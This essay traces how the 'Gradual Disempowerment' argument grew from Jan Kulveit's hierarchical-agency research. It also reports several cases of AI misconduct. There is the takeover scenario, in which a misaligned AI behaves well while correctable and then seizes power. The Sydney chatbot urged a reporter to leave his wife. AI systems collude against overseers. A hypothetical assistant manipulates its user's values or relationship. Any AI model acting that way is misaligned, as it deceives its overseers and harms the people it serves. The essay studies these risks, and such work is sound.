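# How the gradual disempowerment argument grew out of hierarchical-agency thinking

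## What does the gradual disempowerment paper claim?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its own institutions to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing power. As AI systems gradually replace human work and judgement, people would lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost its potential.

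The paper has six authors. Jan Kulveit listed his affiliation as the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas listed Telic Research. The two contributed equally, according to a note on the first page. Nora Ammann listed ACS and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research. Deger Turan listed the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus. David Krueger, of Mila at the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, are machine-learning academics. Kulveit had by then worked for years on hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of its employees.

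### The takeover scenario and the alternative

Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI assumed a faster and more hostile scenario. In these accounts, developers build a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Because power is useful for almost any goal, the system has a reason to acquire it. It may behave well while people can still correct it, then act abruptly once it can win. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, attributes such "conventional accounts" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, among others.

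If the danger is a deceptive machine, researchers should find ways to keep AI systems honest, and regulators should require tests for dangerous capabilities. Kulveit and colleagues think this scenario, together with worries about deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, has motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI.

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues propose depends on AI systems competing successfully with people in almost every role a society has to fill, from paid labour and decision-making to art and companionship. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *Gradual disempowerment* that the process could still run to completion if every effort to prevent scheming and power-seeking AI succeeded. The paper breaks most sharply with earlier work in claiming that methods for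 aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The two scenarios can still occur together. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author conceded that the relationship between them "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". The co-author added that a large part of their interest in the subject came from believing that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely.

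### The six claims

The argument is easier to follow with a hypothetical country whose government gets most of its revenue from taxes on citizens' wages. Over twenty years, AI systems do more and more of the country's work, wages shrink, and the government comes to rely on taxes on AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues use a short version of this example.

*Gradual Disempowerment* first claims that "societal systems" are fairly well aligned with human beings at the moment, but that nothing guarantees they will stay so. These systems are large structures, such as governments and markets, that people act within and that shape their lives. A system, whether an AI or a societal system, is "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The paper explicitly sets aside whether present institutions are just. It claims only that markets and governments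 deliver a good deal of what people want, as in the invented country, where the schools are open and the clinics have doctors. As evidence from the economy, it cites consumer spending, which makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and payment for labour, which has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of humans producing things for other humans.

The second claim is that they are open for two reasons. First, citizens can deliberately steer a system by voting, striking, boycotting a firm or choosing where to work, which produces explicit alignment. Second, the system needs them, which produces alignment that is implicit, because nobody has to aim at it. Even if a country's ministers cared nothing for public opinion, they would still have reason to pay for schools and clinics, because sick and uneducated people earn little and pay little tax. They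 would also need teachers, clerks and police officers, who have wants of their own and can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the importance of implicit alignment "can be hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence".

There is some historical support for this. Robert Wiblin opened his August 2025 interview with Duvenaud by pointing out that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution, probably not by coincidence. The timing fits the idea that governments share power when they need skilled and cooperative citizens, but it also fits other explanations, so it is suggestive at most.

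The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that if societal systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken. In the invented country, the implicit kind goes first, without obvious signs. The treasury's revenue may even rise. Parliament repeals nothing, elections take place on schedule, and the schools stay open out of habit and law. But the government no longer has a financial reason to keep the schools good, and the budget doesn't show this change. Citizens would discover the loss only when they wanted something that the government found inconvenient. The paper draws on rentier states, which live on oil or similar income rather than their citizens' taxes, because they are the nearest existing cases.

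This alone doesn't mean the government will neglect anyone, since governments already look after many people whose work they don't need, in part because those people vote. The argument therefore also requires explicit alignment to weaken, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that it would. A strike has no force when the employer can use AI instead. Consumers with a shrinking share of the money have less to withhold in a boycott. A government that draws its income from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. AI could also give it unprecedented influence over what they believe and do, which would make it harder for them to organise. The third claim probably depends mainly on how much voting and law could achieve without economic leverage.

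A further question is why people would let the reliance fall in the first place. The paper's answer for the economy is that everyone involved faces pressure to do so:

- Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that delegate to faster AI systems.
- Investors prefer AI because a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
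- Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and AI labour has few equivalents.
- People who expect a skill to be automated stop investing in it, which leaves fewer capable humans and makes the switch to AI more attractive still.

Earlier machines exerted some of the same pressures without making people dispensable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was because those machines automated narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which calculation to do, and AI increasingly handles that too.

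The fourth claim is that where a societal system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. For example, the invented country's government may always have had something to gain from discouraging protest, but the cost of an informer on every street limited its surveillance. Cheap AI surveillance would let it act on that incentive much more effectively, even if its revenue still came from taxes on wages.

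The fifth claim is that societal systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others. The sixth claim, the conclusion, is that if several systems drift away from what people want at the same time, people would probably end up disempowered, which *Gradual Disempowerment* defines as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme case, people could no longer secure their own survival.

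Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societal systems have treated people badly in the past. States have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But even the worst of these systems depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They fear that AI would remove this limit on how badly systems can treat people. No society has ever operated without human labour, so we can't tell from history whether they are right, and they qualify their later claims with "might", "could" and "likely".

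### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome would be depends on how far the process goes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps much wealthier than today, but their share of economic influence falls. They might live on investments, government redistribution or a universal basic income. Growth would be fast, and the prosperity could hide this loss of influence. By the end, almost all economic activity might serve AI systems, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to human life. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living drops, because humanity could no longer choose what its resources are used for.

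In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared disempowerment to the decline of a monarchy. A king begins with absolute power and owns everything, but his successors end up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. Royal families can still live very well in that position, so the comparison fits relative disempowerment better than the more serious kind.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outbidding humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can no longer afford necessities while total output grows. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because human customers would account for too little of the spending. The authors argue that lost influence could therefore lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes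 a substantial part of the world's resources, which people in this scenario can no longer secure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same distinction to culture and states. In the invented country, disempowerment might be relative if citizens received generous payments from a government whose decisions they could no longer affect. It would become absolute if the payments stopped and citizens had no way to restore them.

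### Mutual reinforcement and shifted burdens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that what they call mutual reinforcement would make it hard for people to use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for redistribution if the economy stops paying them. Companies that profit from replacing people have an interest in laws and public attitudes that permit it, and they can use their profits to influence both. More permissive laws and attitudes then let them replace more people, which increases their economic power again. Competition makes this cycle hard to leave, because those who resist the pressure eventually lose their place to those who don't.

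Even a successful correction can shift the burden from one system to another. Suppose voters in the invented country win a basic income, funded by a tax on AI companies. Their purchasing power recovers. But they used to have influence through both their work and their vote, and now their income and their political voice both depend on the state. The same tax also freed the treasury from relying on their wages for revenue. Redistribution could still be the right policy, and it would certainly be better than destitution, but it protects people only as long as they keep control of the government, which the third claim puts in doubt.

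### Publication

"Gradual Disempowerment" appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025. On 30 January it appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, and Kulveit linked to it from the Effective Altruism Forum the same day. A shorter version followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held from 13 to 19 July 2025. This version is a position paper, a format for arguing a view, and fills eleven pages of the proceedings.

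The January title, *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, named a class of risks. For ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) changed it to an assertion, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They shortened the abstract but kept its main steps, including the explicit and implicit mechanisms, the mutual reinforcement and the irreversible loss. The wording changed most in the fourth claim. In January they wrote that AI might make matters worse "to the extent that" societal systems reward outcomes people don't want. In the ICML abstract they write that AI may amplify "existing misalignments", which assumes that the systems already reward such outcomes. The lay summary on the conference's website repeats the January executive summary, including the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits.

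### Three grades of evidence for the argument's origins

Evidence about where the argument came from varies in strength. The best evidence is an author's own statement that an earlier idea led to the paper, since the author was there, although people do tidy up their memories of how they reached a conclusion. A citation is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the authors knew a work and thought it relevant by the time they finished writing. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor for the steadiness of labour's share of income, but that is little reason to think the idea of gradual disempowerment came from him. The weakest evidence is resemblance, where an earlier text makes a similar argument but has no other connection to the paper, because people who think about institutions and incentives can arrive at the same point independently. Resemblance deserves more weight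 when one of the six authors wrote the earlier text, since the idea was then certainly available to them, but it still can't show that the paper grew out of that text.

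## What is hierarchical agency, and why did Kulveit want a theory of it?

Hierarchical agency occurs when it makes sense to treat both a whole and its parts as agents, meaning things with beliefs and goals. For example, a company might decide to open an office in Warsaw while each of its employees decides whether to move there. Kulveit calls the company the superagent and the employees its subagents. He also uses "hierarchical agency" to name the mathematical theory of such cases that he hoped to develop. He was writing about the subject by 2018, about six years before the gradual disempowerment paper.

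### When a group counts as an agent

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, Kulveit explains when a group of agents is itself an agent. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ask what the thing is built to do. In the intentional stance, we assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Kulveit calls a group a superagent if taking the intentional stance towards the whole group helps us predict what it will do.

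A company usually passes the test of whether it's useful to treat it as an agent. If a supermarket chain cuts its prices when a rival opens across the road, it's much easier to derive this from the assumption that the chain wants to keep its customers and believes the rival will take them than from the temperament of every manager involved. A random crowd in a shopping centre fails the test, because we'd predict it better from the behaviour of individual shoppers and the physics of crowds than from any goal we might attribute to the crowd as a whole. Claude proposed both examples, and Kulveit accepted them. He added that he had no satisfactory answer yet to what makes a real superagent, so usefulness is only a working test.

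A superagent is "above" its members in the hierarchy only in the sense that it contains them. When a commenter asked Kulveit whether the key question was simply whether the agents at the top were aligned, he replied that the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. He gave the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency as a society but not very much.

### A mind as a collection of agents

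Kulveit started from the individual human mind. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), he combined two ideas from neuroscience, predictive processing and active inference, with the older idea that a mind has many parts. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input using layers of models, which range from simple sensations to abstract concepts, and corrects the models when the predictions fail. Active inference adds that the brain can also reduce prediction errors by getting the person to change the world to match the prediction. For example, a brain that "predicts" a full stomach can get the person to eat.

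Kulveit guessed that evolution had placed goal-directed parts inside this machinery. Each part tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, and signals an error when the variable is not where it should be. The parts share one body and compete over what it does, so they are in something like a game.

If this is right, it casts doubt on a common assumption in AI research, that a person has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Kulveit thought a utility function might describe each part better than the whole person. He compared the mind to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any given round, although both would do better if both cooperated. Each player can have consistent preferences, but the sequence of joint results (both betray, then one does, then neither) need not look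 like the choices of a single agent maximising a utility function. An AI system that tries to work out such a person's utility function and act on it may be looking for a function that doesn't exist.

He also asked what would happen to such a mind if it became smarter. The parts might not gain equally, so a balance that held while they thought slowly could break down once they thought faster. Pressure to behave consistently might lead one part to take control and suppress the rest. And an AI system that learned mainly from the conscious, talkative part of a person might pick up society's norms and mistake them for the person's own values. Kulveit found this worrying because, for ideas that spread from mind to mind, "humans are just a substrate, and not necessarily the best one". A substrate is whatever an agent's thinking physically runs on, and Kulveit used the word again in his later work.

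Kulveit warned readers that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. In the comments, he gave a probability of 0.95 that predictive processing is right as an account of perception, 0.6 that active inference is a basic design principle of the brain, and 0.8 that the picture of competing parts is right.

### Alignment with someone in conflict

In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) announced itself on LessWrong with a toy model of internal conflict that leaves out the neuroscience. In the model, an AI is supposed to serve a principal, H. The parts of H, p₁ to pₙ, want different things but share a world model, and an aggregation rule Σ, such as voting, turns their wants into action. An alignment function f takes H as its input and is meant to yield an aligned AI, A = f(H). But "what H wants" could mean several things, and f has to be defined in terms of one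 of them.

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) uses examples to show what could follow from different choices about what an AI should serve. The AI could serve the output of Σ, so that it does what the person actually asks for. If someone who also cares about friends, family, sport and art asks to be made more productive at work, the assistant could comply by making them care less about those other things, which would override some of the person's parts. Alternatively, the AI could serve the parts directly and combine their wishes by some better method of its own. Asked to help choose a holiday for the person and their partner, it might simulate years of the person's inner deliberation, conclude that they would eventually want to leave the partner, and book somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. This would override the person's own way of reaching decisions.

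Kulveit and Hadshar call such a principal self-unaligned. They treat alignment as a relation between two systems and ask whether a human would be aligned with themselves. On most existing proposals, the answer is no or unclear.

Kulveit and Hadshar's real example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment, though the reporter presumably also wanted a shocking story, and he got a famous one. Microsoft wanted a chatbot that was harmless, helpful and engaging, and these aims conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that if nobody has specified how an AI should resolve conflicts within its principal, almost anything it does will count as aligned with something. They don't conclude that Sydney was well aligned.

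Letting the parts bargain might solve this. A commenter on the 2018 post thought it would even be good news if the mind consisted of many agents with their own utility functions, since we'd then only need a fair way to divide things among them. Kulveit and Hadshar are less hopeful, partly because of a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that acts for several players with different beliefs. Critch proved that if the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one player better off without making another worse off, the machine must over time give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what it observes. A part of the mind that forecasts badly would therefore lose influence, however important its wishes were. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel". They also suspect that parts whose values are easy to compute would have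 an advantage, since they'd have more capacity left for forecasting.

Another commenter replied that there are bound to be several stable ways of settling a person's conflicts, and that plenty of them are good. Kulveit answered that he worried instead that if you don't understand the process you've set up, you will end up somewhere bad. He would trust a group of humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. This seems right, and it's a reason to understand the process, but it doesn't show that understanding it requires a general theory of superagents.

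The toy model applies when H is a group as well as when H is a person, which connects the work on minds to the work on institutions. If the parts are citizens and Σ is an election, H is a country, and an AI that serves the country faces the same choice between following the election result and following the citizens' separate wishes.

### A vertical game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each agent's best choice depends on what others do, as when two airlines set fares on the same route. According to the ACS announcement, almost all of it deals with "horizontal" relations between agents on one level. The relation between an airline and its pilots is "vertical", and the group thought mathematics had no comparably good way to describe such relations. We can describe them informally. When people complain that a movement is turning its followers into cultists, they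 are describing a superagent that makes its parts less like agents and becomes more like one itself. A team can also be in conflict with the company it belongs to, partly over the loyalty of individual employees.

Kulveit argued for a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency mostly by analogy. In the 2024 dialogue, he said that before John von Neumann and Thomas Schelling, people's understanding of cooperation and conflict was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics. Most of them probably didn't think mathematics could help with anything so human. He hoped for a similar breakthrough that would bring together what people half-know about companies, organisms and divided minds. The analogy is encouraging because it shows that this has happened once, but many scattered subjects have never been unified this way.

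Kulveit also gave a more specific reason when a commenter suggested that AI alignment research leans too heavily on formal methods. Developers can state a training objective as a mathematical quantity, such as the difference between two probability distributions, or in ordinary words, such as "be honest". An objective in words depends on how the model interprets them. Kulveit thought this worked in current systems because the training that relies on it is fairly shallow, but that under much heavier training the model's idea of honesty could drift far from ours. He thought a formal account of how values should develop would be more likely to survive as systems became more capable.

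In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit made the same complaint about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit asked what the equations looked like, and he and Filan agreed that there weren't any. He most wanted to be able to write down something like kindness, in the sense of a superagent being kind to its subagents.

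Between them, the 2022 announcement and the 2024 dialogue set out what the theory would have to do:

- It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that a company and an employee are both "agents". Kulveit's example of a failure is a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent and can't take part in the next round.
- That object should represent intentions. Kulveit thought that Cartesian Frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, went in roughly the right direction but suited actions better than beliefs or goals.
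- Influence should run both upward, from employees to company, and downward, from company to employees.
- Each level should be able to hold its own beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A company may want its employees to be more loyal.
- It should be rich enough for real situations, such as conflicts between levels, or a superagent that gains agency at the expense of its subagents.

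The last of these cases is the closest to gradual disempowerment.

The demand for a single type at every level is also the easiest to doubt. One commenter on the dialogue noted that in physics the rules for small parts often don't apply to the large systems they compose, and warned against assuming that agents and subagents interact in the same way. Another observed that companies and mobs seem less agent-like than people, and that they form and dissolve all the time, whereas game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players. Kulveit could accommodate degrees of agency, as the tea society suggests, but a theory that also covered how agents form and dissolve would be harder to find.

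### What existing theories leave out

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. It covers this upward direction well. We can use it to check whether a voting rule treats voters equally, or whether it can produce contradictory results. But it takes the voters' preferences as given, so it can't easily describe a government that tries to make its voters more patriotic. Kulveit and Hadshar also noted that the work they knew of usually assumed that everyone shares the same picture of the world, and that it neglected the limits on people's thinking and the way their preferences change.

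Markets do better, since traders' orders move the price and the price changes what traders do. When Filan brought up models that treat a mind as an auction among many small bidders, Kulveit said on AXRP that the relation between a market and its traders was a very good topic to think about. His main doubt was that bids are too limited a way for traders to interact. Employees talk, advise each other and form factions, and if traders can make even a few deals outside the market, its behaviour changes. He also wanted to describe people who sabotage themselves, which he thought would be hard to do with a market model.

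In a market, agents with less computing power can lose out to those with more, and Kulveit and Hadshar feared that values that need a lot of computation would shrink for the same reason. Filan noted that one of the auction models avoids this by giving every bidder some cash, so even unlucky bidders can eventually bid again, and he compared this to welfare. It's a sensible fix, but somebody has to add it from outside, and Kulveit wanted a theory that could explain why a superagent would treat its weaker parts well.

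Kulveit preferred to start from active inference, which represents more or less everything as beliefs, including goals, which it treats as predictions that the agent acts to fulfil. A company and an employee could then be modelled as the same type of object. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and corrections also pass up and down between layers, which would allow the theory to represent influence in both directions.

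The weakness of active inference had already come up in the comments on the 2018 post. A sceptical commenter pointed out that researchers had extended predictive processing to action in several ways, and that at least one version could reproduce ordinary utility maximisation exactly. Evidence about behaviour then can't decide between the two, so the choice is a matter of taste. The commenter also thought the theory handled curiosity badly, since an agent that wants accurate predictions should avoid surprises, while people and animals often look for them. Kulveit agreed that something was missing. He gave only a 0.1 probability that Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, had a complete account of motivation, which is why he added the goal-directed parts.

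These are objections to active inference as a description of brains. It could be wrong about brains and still work as a mathematical description of companies, but its flexibility is a problem for both uses. A formalism that can represent any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal gives us little help in deciding which groups are agents.

Economists may already have more of the answer than the ACS announcement implied. ACS acknowledged in a footnote that economics, sociology and other fields offer partial or less formal answers, but one commenter on the announcement wrote that organisational economics contains a great deal of game theory about vertical relationships, especially between a firm and its managers, employees and contractors. The commenter conceded that these economic fields haven't solved their own problems, perhaps because the phenomena are too complex for simple solutions. That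 could mean there is room for a better theory, or that the simple and powerful one Kulveit hoped for doesn't exist.

### A toy model of collective intent

The most concrete mathematics in the discussion of the 2024 dialogue came from a commenter. They weren't entirely convinced by the hierarchical framing, but thought somebody should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. Their model, which they called extremely simplistic, turns this into a question about choices.

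Let D be the set of decisions open to an agent, W the set of possible worlds and O the set of outcomes. A known process G takes a decision and a world and returns a probability distribution over outcomes. In symbols, G: D × W → ΔO, where ΔO stands for the set of all such distributions. We observe that the agent has made some decision d\*. We can ascribe intent to it if we can find a belief and a utility function that make d\* the agent's one best option. The belief ζ: D → ΔW gives the probability of each world, and these probabilities may depend on the agent's own decision. The utility function u: O → ℝ gives each outcome a number. The condition is that d\* must be the unique maximum, over all decisions d, of

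E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w).

To apply the same condition to a group, we treat its members as if they were one agent. The group's decisions are all the combinations of its members' choices, and everyone outside the group becomes part of its world.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and the outcome is the resulting pair of faces. Both choose to flip. Taken separately, each can have intent, because we can imagine that they are playing matching pennies, which Ann wins if the faces match and Ben wins if they differ. Ann might believe that Ben will show tails if she chooses heads, show heads if she chooses tails, and flip if she flips. She then expects to lose for certain if she chooses heads or tails and to win half the time if she flips, so flipping is her unique best option. The same reasoning works for Ben if he believes that Ann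 will match any definite choice he makes. The model allows these beliefs, even though they are odd.

Ann and Ben can also be treated as one agent. Nobody is left outside the pair, so there is only one possible world and beliefs no longer matter. If both flip coins, each of the four results has a probability of one quarter, and the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so some definite pair of choices always does at least as well. Flipping therefore can't be the unique best option under any utility function, and the pair has no collective intent. If both choose heads, a utility function that gives 1 to heads–heads and 0 to everything else makes their choice uniquely best, so they do have collective intent. In general, for a decision to show intent when there is only one possible world, the distribution it produces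 must be an exposed point of the convex hull of all the available distributions, which is roughly a corner of the shape they span. Here the shape is a tetrahedron with the four definite results at its corners, and flipping two coins produces the point in the middle.

The model meets Kulveit's first demand because it treats individuals and groups as the same type of object. It also shows that a group of agents may not itself be an agent. But it counts far too many groups as agents. Suppose the outcome records where every shopper in the shopping-centre crowd goes. If each shopper walks somewhere definite, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that pattern and 0 to every other, and the crowd then has collective intent. To agree with the intentional-stance test, the model would need to penalise explanations that merely restate what happened. It also cannot represent a group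 that wants to change its own members. The commenter thought a full version would require several other unfinished theories, starting with a better theory of single agents.

### The state of the theory

No formal theory of hierarchical agency existed in 2024. That May, Kulveit told AXRP that developing one was "a bit of a moonshot project" for ACS, and remarked that inventing game theory had taken some of the best mathematicians of the last century. ACS was also working on problems where it expected clearer progress, such as modelling agents with limited capacity for thought, and on experiments on how AI systems interact. The November dialogue lists what a theory should achieve but leaves the formal concepts for later.

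It's unclear whether ACS has published such a theory since. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, a survey of research agendas, lists the dialogue itself among the outputs in this area, next to a related theory by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on it. So by January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* could have taken from hierarchical agency a way of describing institutions and a set of questions about how they treat the people in them, but not a theorem.

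### Are minds really made of agents?

One commenter on the dialogue thought it was wrong to picture the mind as made up of agents. That idea has been around since Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the commenter said it is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. In the commenter's view, one can model a person that way, but the model isn't very useful. The commenter expected the same of the first human-level AI systems, whose separate components wouldn't behave much like agents. Kulveit had already told the commenter that he expected such systems to be composite in much the way a human mind is.

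The evidence for Kulveit's side is thin. In 2018 he cited psychotherapy that treats a patient's inner parts as persons, his own experience of meditation, and the fact that people act against their own interests. All of this fits a mind made of agents, but it would also fit a mind whose components merely push it toward different actions. It is also easy to describe something as several agents. A commenter on the 2022 announcement, who was working on shard theory (an account of how values form in people and in trained AI systems), noted that we can call a three-layer neural network one agent, or three agents that pass messages to each other, without changing anything about how it learns. If both descriptions are always available, we have to choose between them by how well they help us predict, and the sceptic says the subagent description doesn't help.

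The objection matters much less for companies and states. Employees and citizens are clearly agents, so any doubt is about the superagent (the company or state itself), which is where the intentional stance is most useful. A reader can reject the 2018 model of the mind entirely and still accept that companies pursue goals their employees don't share.

### Is it the wrong problem?

Yudkowsky made the harshest criticism in a comment on the 2022 announcement, where he attacked the idea of an "alignment interface". ACS used this term for the boundary between any two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI, or a government and a developer. ACS complained that most research picks one interface and assumes the others won't affect it much, because it expected the problems to interact strongly. For example, an AI system that is very good at modelling and persuading people would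 affect politics as well as its own users.

Yudkowsky answered that the interface between "AI developers" and "one AI" is much harder and more lethal than all the others, and different in kind. He said nobody knew how to build a very capable AI that wouldn't kill everyone, and the skills needed to find out had almost nothing in common with those needed to manage a laboratory or a government. In his view, a diagram that showed all the interfaces side by side let people work on something easier and believe it bore on the hard problem. He didn't object to work on AI governance, provided the people doing it admitted it couldn't succeed without a technical solution.

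One defender of the announcement replied that the disagreement came from a deeper one about whether AI progress is continuous. Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between AI systems too weak to help and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If progress is mostly continuous, no single system gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and politics becomes very strange well before the dangerous period. How people and institutions coordinate then becomes part of the technical problem. The defender admitted that they would be much more pessimistic about their own work if they expected progress to be more discrete.

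A third participant objected that this reply treated separate assumptions as though they had to be true or false together. These included that AI progress will be slow and that systems too weak to be dangerous could still help with alignment. A fourth, who had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did, didn't think continuity was the crux. They have a point, because one could expect gradual progress and still think that nearly all of the danger lies in the relation between developers and their AI.

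Another defender made an argument that doesn't depend on the speed of progress. They said that research on developers and one AI rests on the assumption that we know what success would mean, when we have only a rough idea. Kulveit argued similarly on AXRP that even with one human and one AI, the human's conflicting desires make it unclear what the AI should do. This is a good answer to the charge that the work has nothing to do with the technical problem. It is a weaker answer on priorities, since Yudkowsky could reply that nobody was close to knowing how to build an AI that satisfied any reasonable reading of its developers' wishes, even a crude one.

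The theory of vertical relations, meaning those between larger agents and their parts, looks most urgent to people who expect companies and states to remain powerful as AI improves. When one of the theory's defenders tried to locate the source of a disagreement with another participant, one question was whether existing non-human agents, such as companies and states, will move important parts of their thinking onto AI if progress is continuous.

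## When did the theory become a warning about human influence?

Kulveit gave the core of the gradual disempowerment argument in a podcast interview in May 2024, eight months before the paper came out. Most of its parts were older. In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) had suggested that companies and states could keep their power while machines took over their thinking. In April 2023 Kulveit told Czech journalists that people might slowly lose all influence over decisions. In the 2024 interview, Kulveit added an explanation of why companies and states that think with machines would stop serving people.

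### The 2022 announcement

When ACS announced itself, it called the lack of a theory of hierarchical agency a critical bottleneck for AI alignment, and gave part of its reason in a footnote. Superagents such as companies and states are already very powerful, often more so than any individual. In a continuous takeoff, where AI improves without a sudden jump, ACS expected them to keep that power while their substrate "gradually changes from humans to machines".

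A bank could replace its loan officers with AI systems, then its analysts, then most of its managers, without anyone founding a new bank. Customers and regulators could still predict what it would do from the same goals as before, such as making profitable loans and keeping its licence. Writers on AI risk usually asked what goals a newly built machine would have. The footnote instead describes an existing agent that keeps its goals while AI systems take over its thinking.

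ACS offered this as a "rough and informal intuition pump". It isn't yet a warning, because the footnote would apply equally well to a kind or a cruel state that ran on computers.

The same announcement described a project on "ecosystems of AI services", which ACS said was inspired by parts of Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*. Drexler, an engineer, had argued that advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a limited task, instead of as one agent with its own plans. ACS adopted this picture of many systems that differ in power, specialisation and agency, and defined the scenario as one in which no single agent is strong enough to take over the rest.

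ACS didn't think this condition made the ecosystem safe. It wanted to know whether competition would push the whole system towards some typical form that nobody had chosen. It also wanted to study "molochs", its name for emergent patterns that acquire some agency and start to pursue their own goals. In an invented example, the pricing systems of several airlines might each learn that fares stay high when none of them undercuts the others. The industry would then behave as if it wanted high fares, even though nobody told the systems to form a cartel and none of them contains a plan for one. ACS compared molochs to the "influence-seeking patterns" that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described.

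Drexler's influence on ACS is therefore documented, though the acknowledgement concerns a research project and not the 2025 paper. ACS mostly took from him the setting, a world with many capable systems, none of which rules the others. The molochs are closer to hierarchical agency, since they are wholes with goals that their parts may lack.

### If the machines obey

Kulveit soon used this setting to criticise the takeover scenario. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued on LessWrong that a large population of AI systems, each no more capable than a person, could defeat humanity if they worked together. In a comment on 9 June 2022, Kulveit called parts of this unrealistic, arguing that corporations and other superagents would run most of the systems, want them to be obedient, and use other AI systems to check on them. Arguments for collusion often assume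 that AI systems could inspect each other's code and so trust each other, but Kulveit didn't see why systems with different owners would be open to such inspection.

He added that the result might be no safer. Agency would be spread across AI systems, corporations, states and individual people, and "we don't know how to align this with humanity either".

Karnofsky replied that Kulveit seemed to be assuming powerful alignment techniques, which many researchers didn't expect, and that the post was only about what would happen if AI systems did aim to defeat humanity. Kulveit answered that his point was about coordination, and that most of the ways AI systems might come to trust each other would also help the people overseeing them. If the systems plotted by email, for example, an overseer could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan. Another commenter doubted that companies would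 be that careful as overseers, because they tend to put a competitive edge ahead of long-term safety.

Whoever was right about collusion, Kulveit's comment contains an idea that became central to the paper. Humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because the owners are superagents, such as corporations and states, whose goals may differ from those of the people in them. But Kulveit gave no reason to expect a bad result. Not knowing how to align these superagents with humanity doesn't mean they will become less aligned than they are now.

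### Several transitions, in some order

In the post *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (February 2023) argued against thinking of a single moment at which AI overtakes people. According to the credit note, the ideas were mostly Kulveit's and Hadshar did most of the writing. They divided the history of any domain, such as chess or programming, into up to three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI systems. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI systems outperform either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is negligible or makes things worse.

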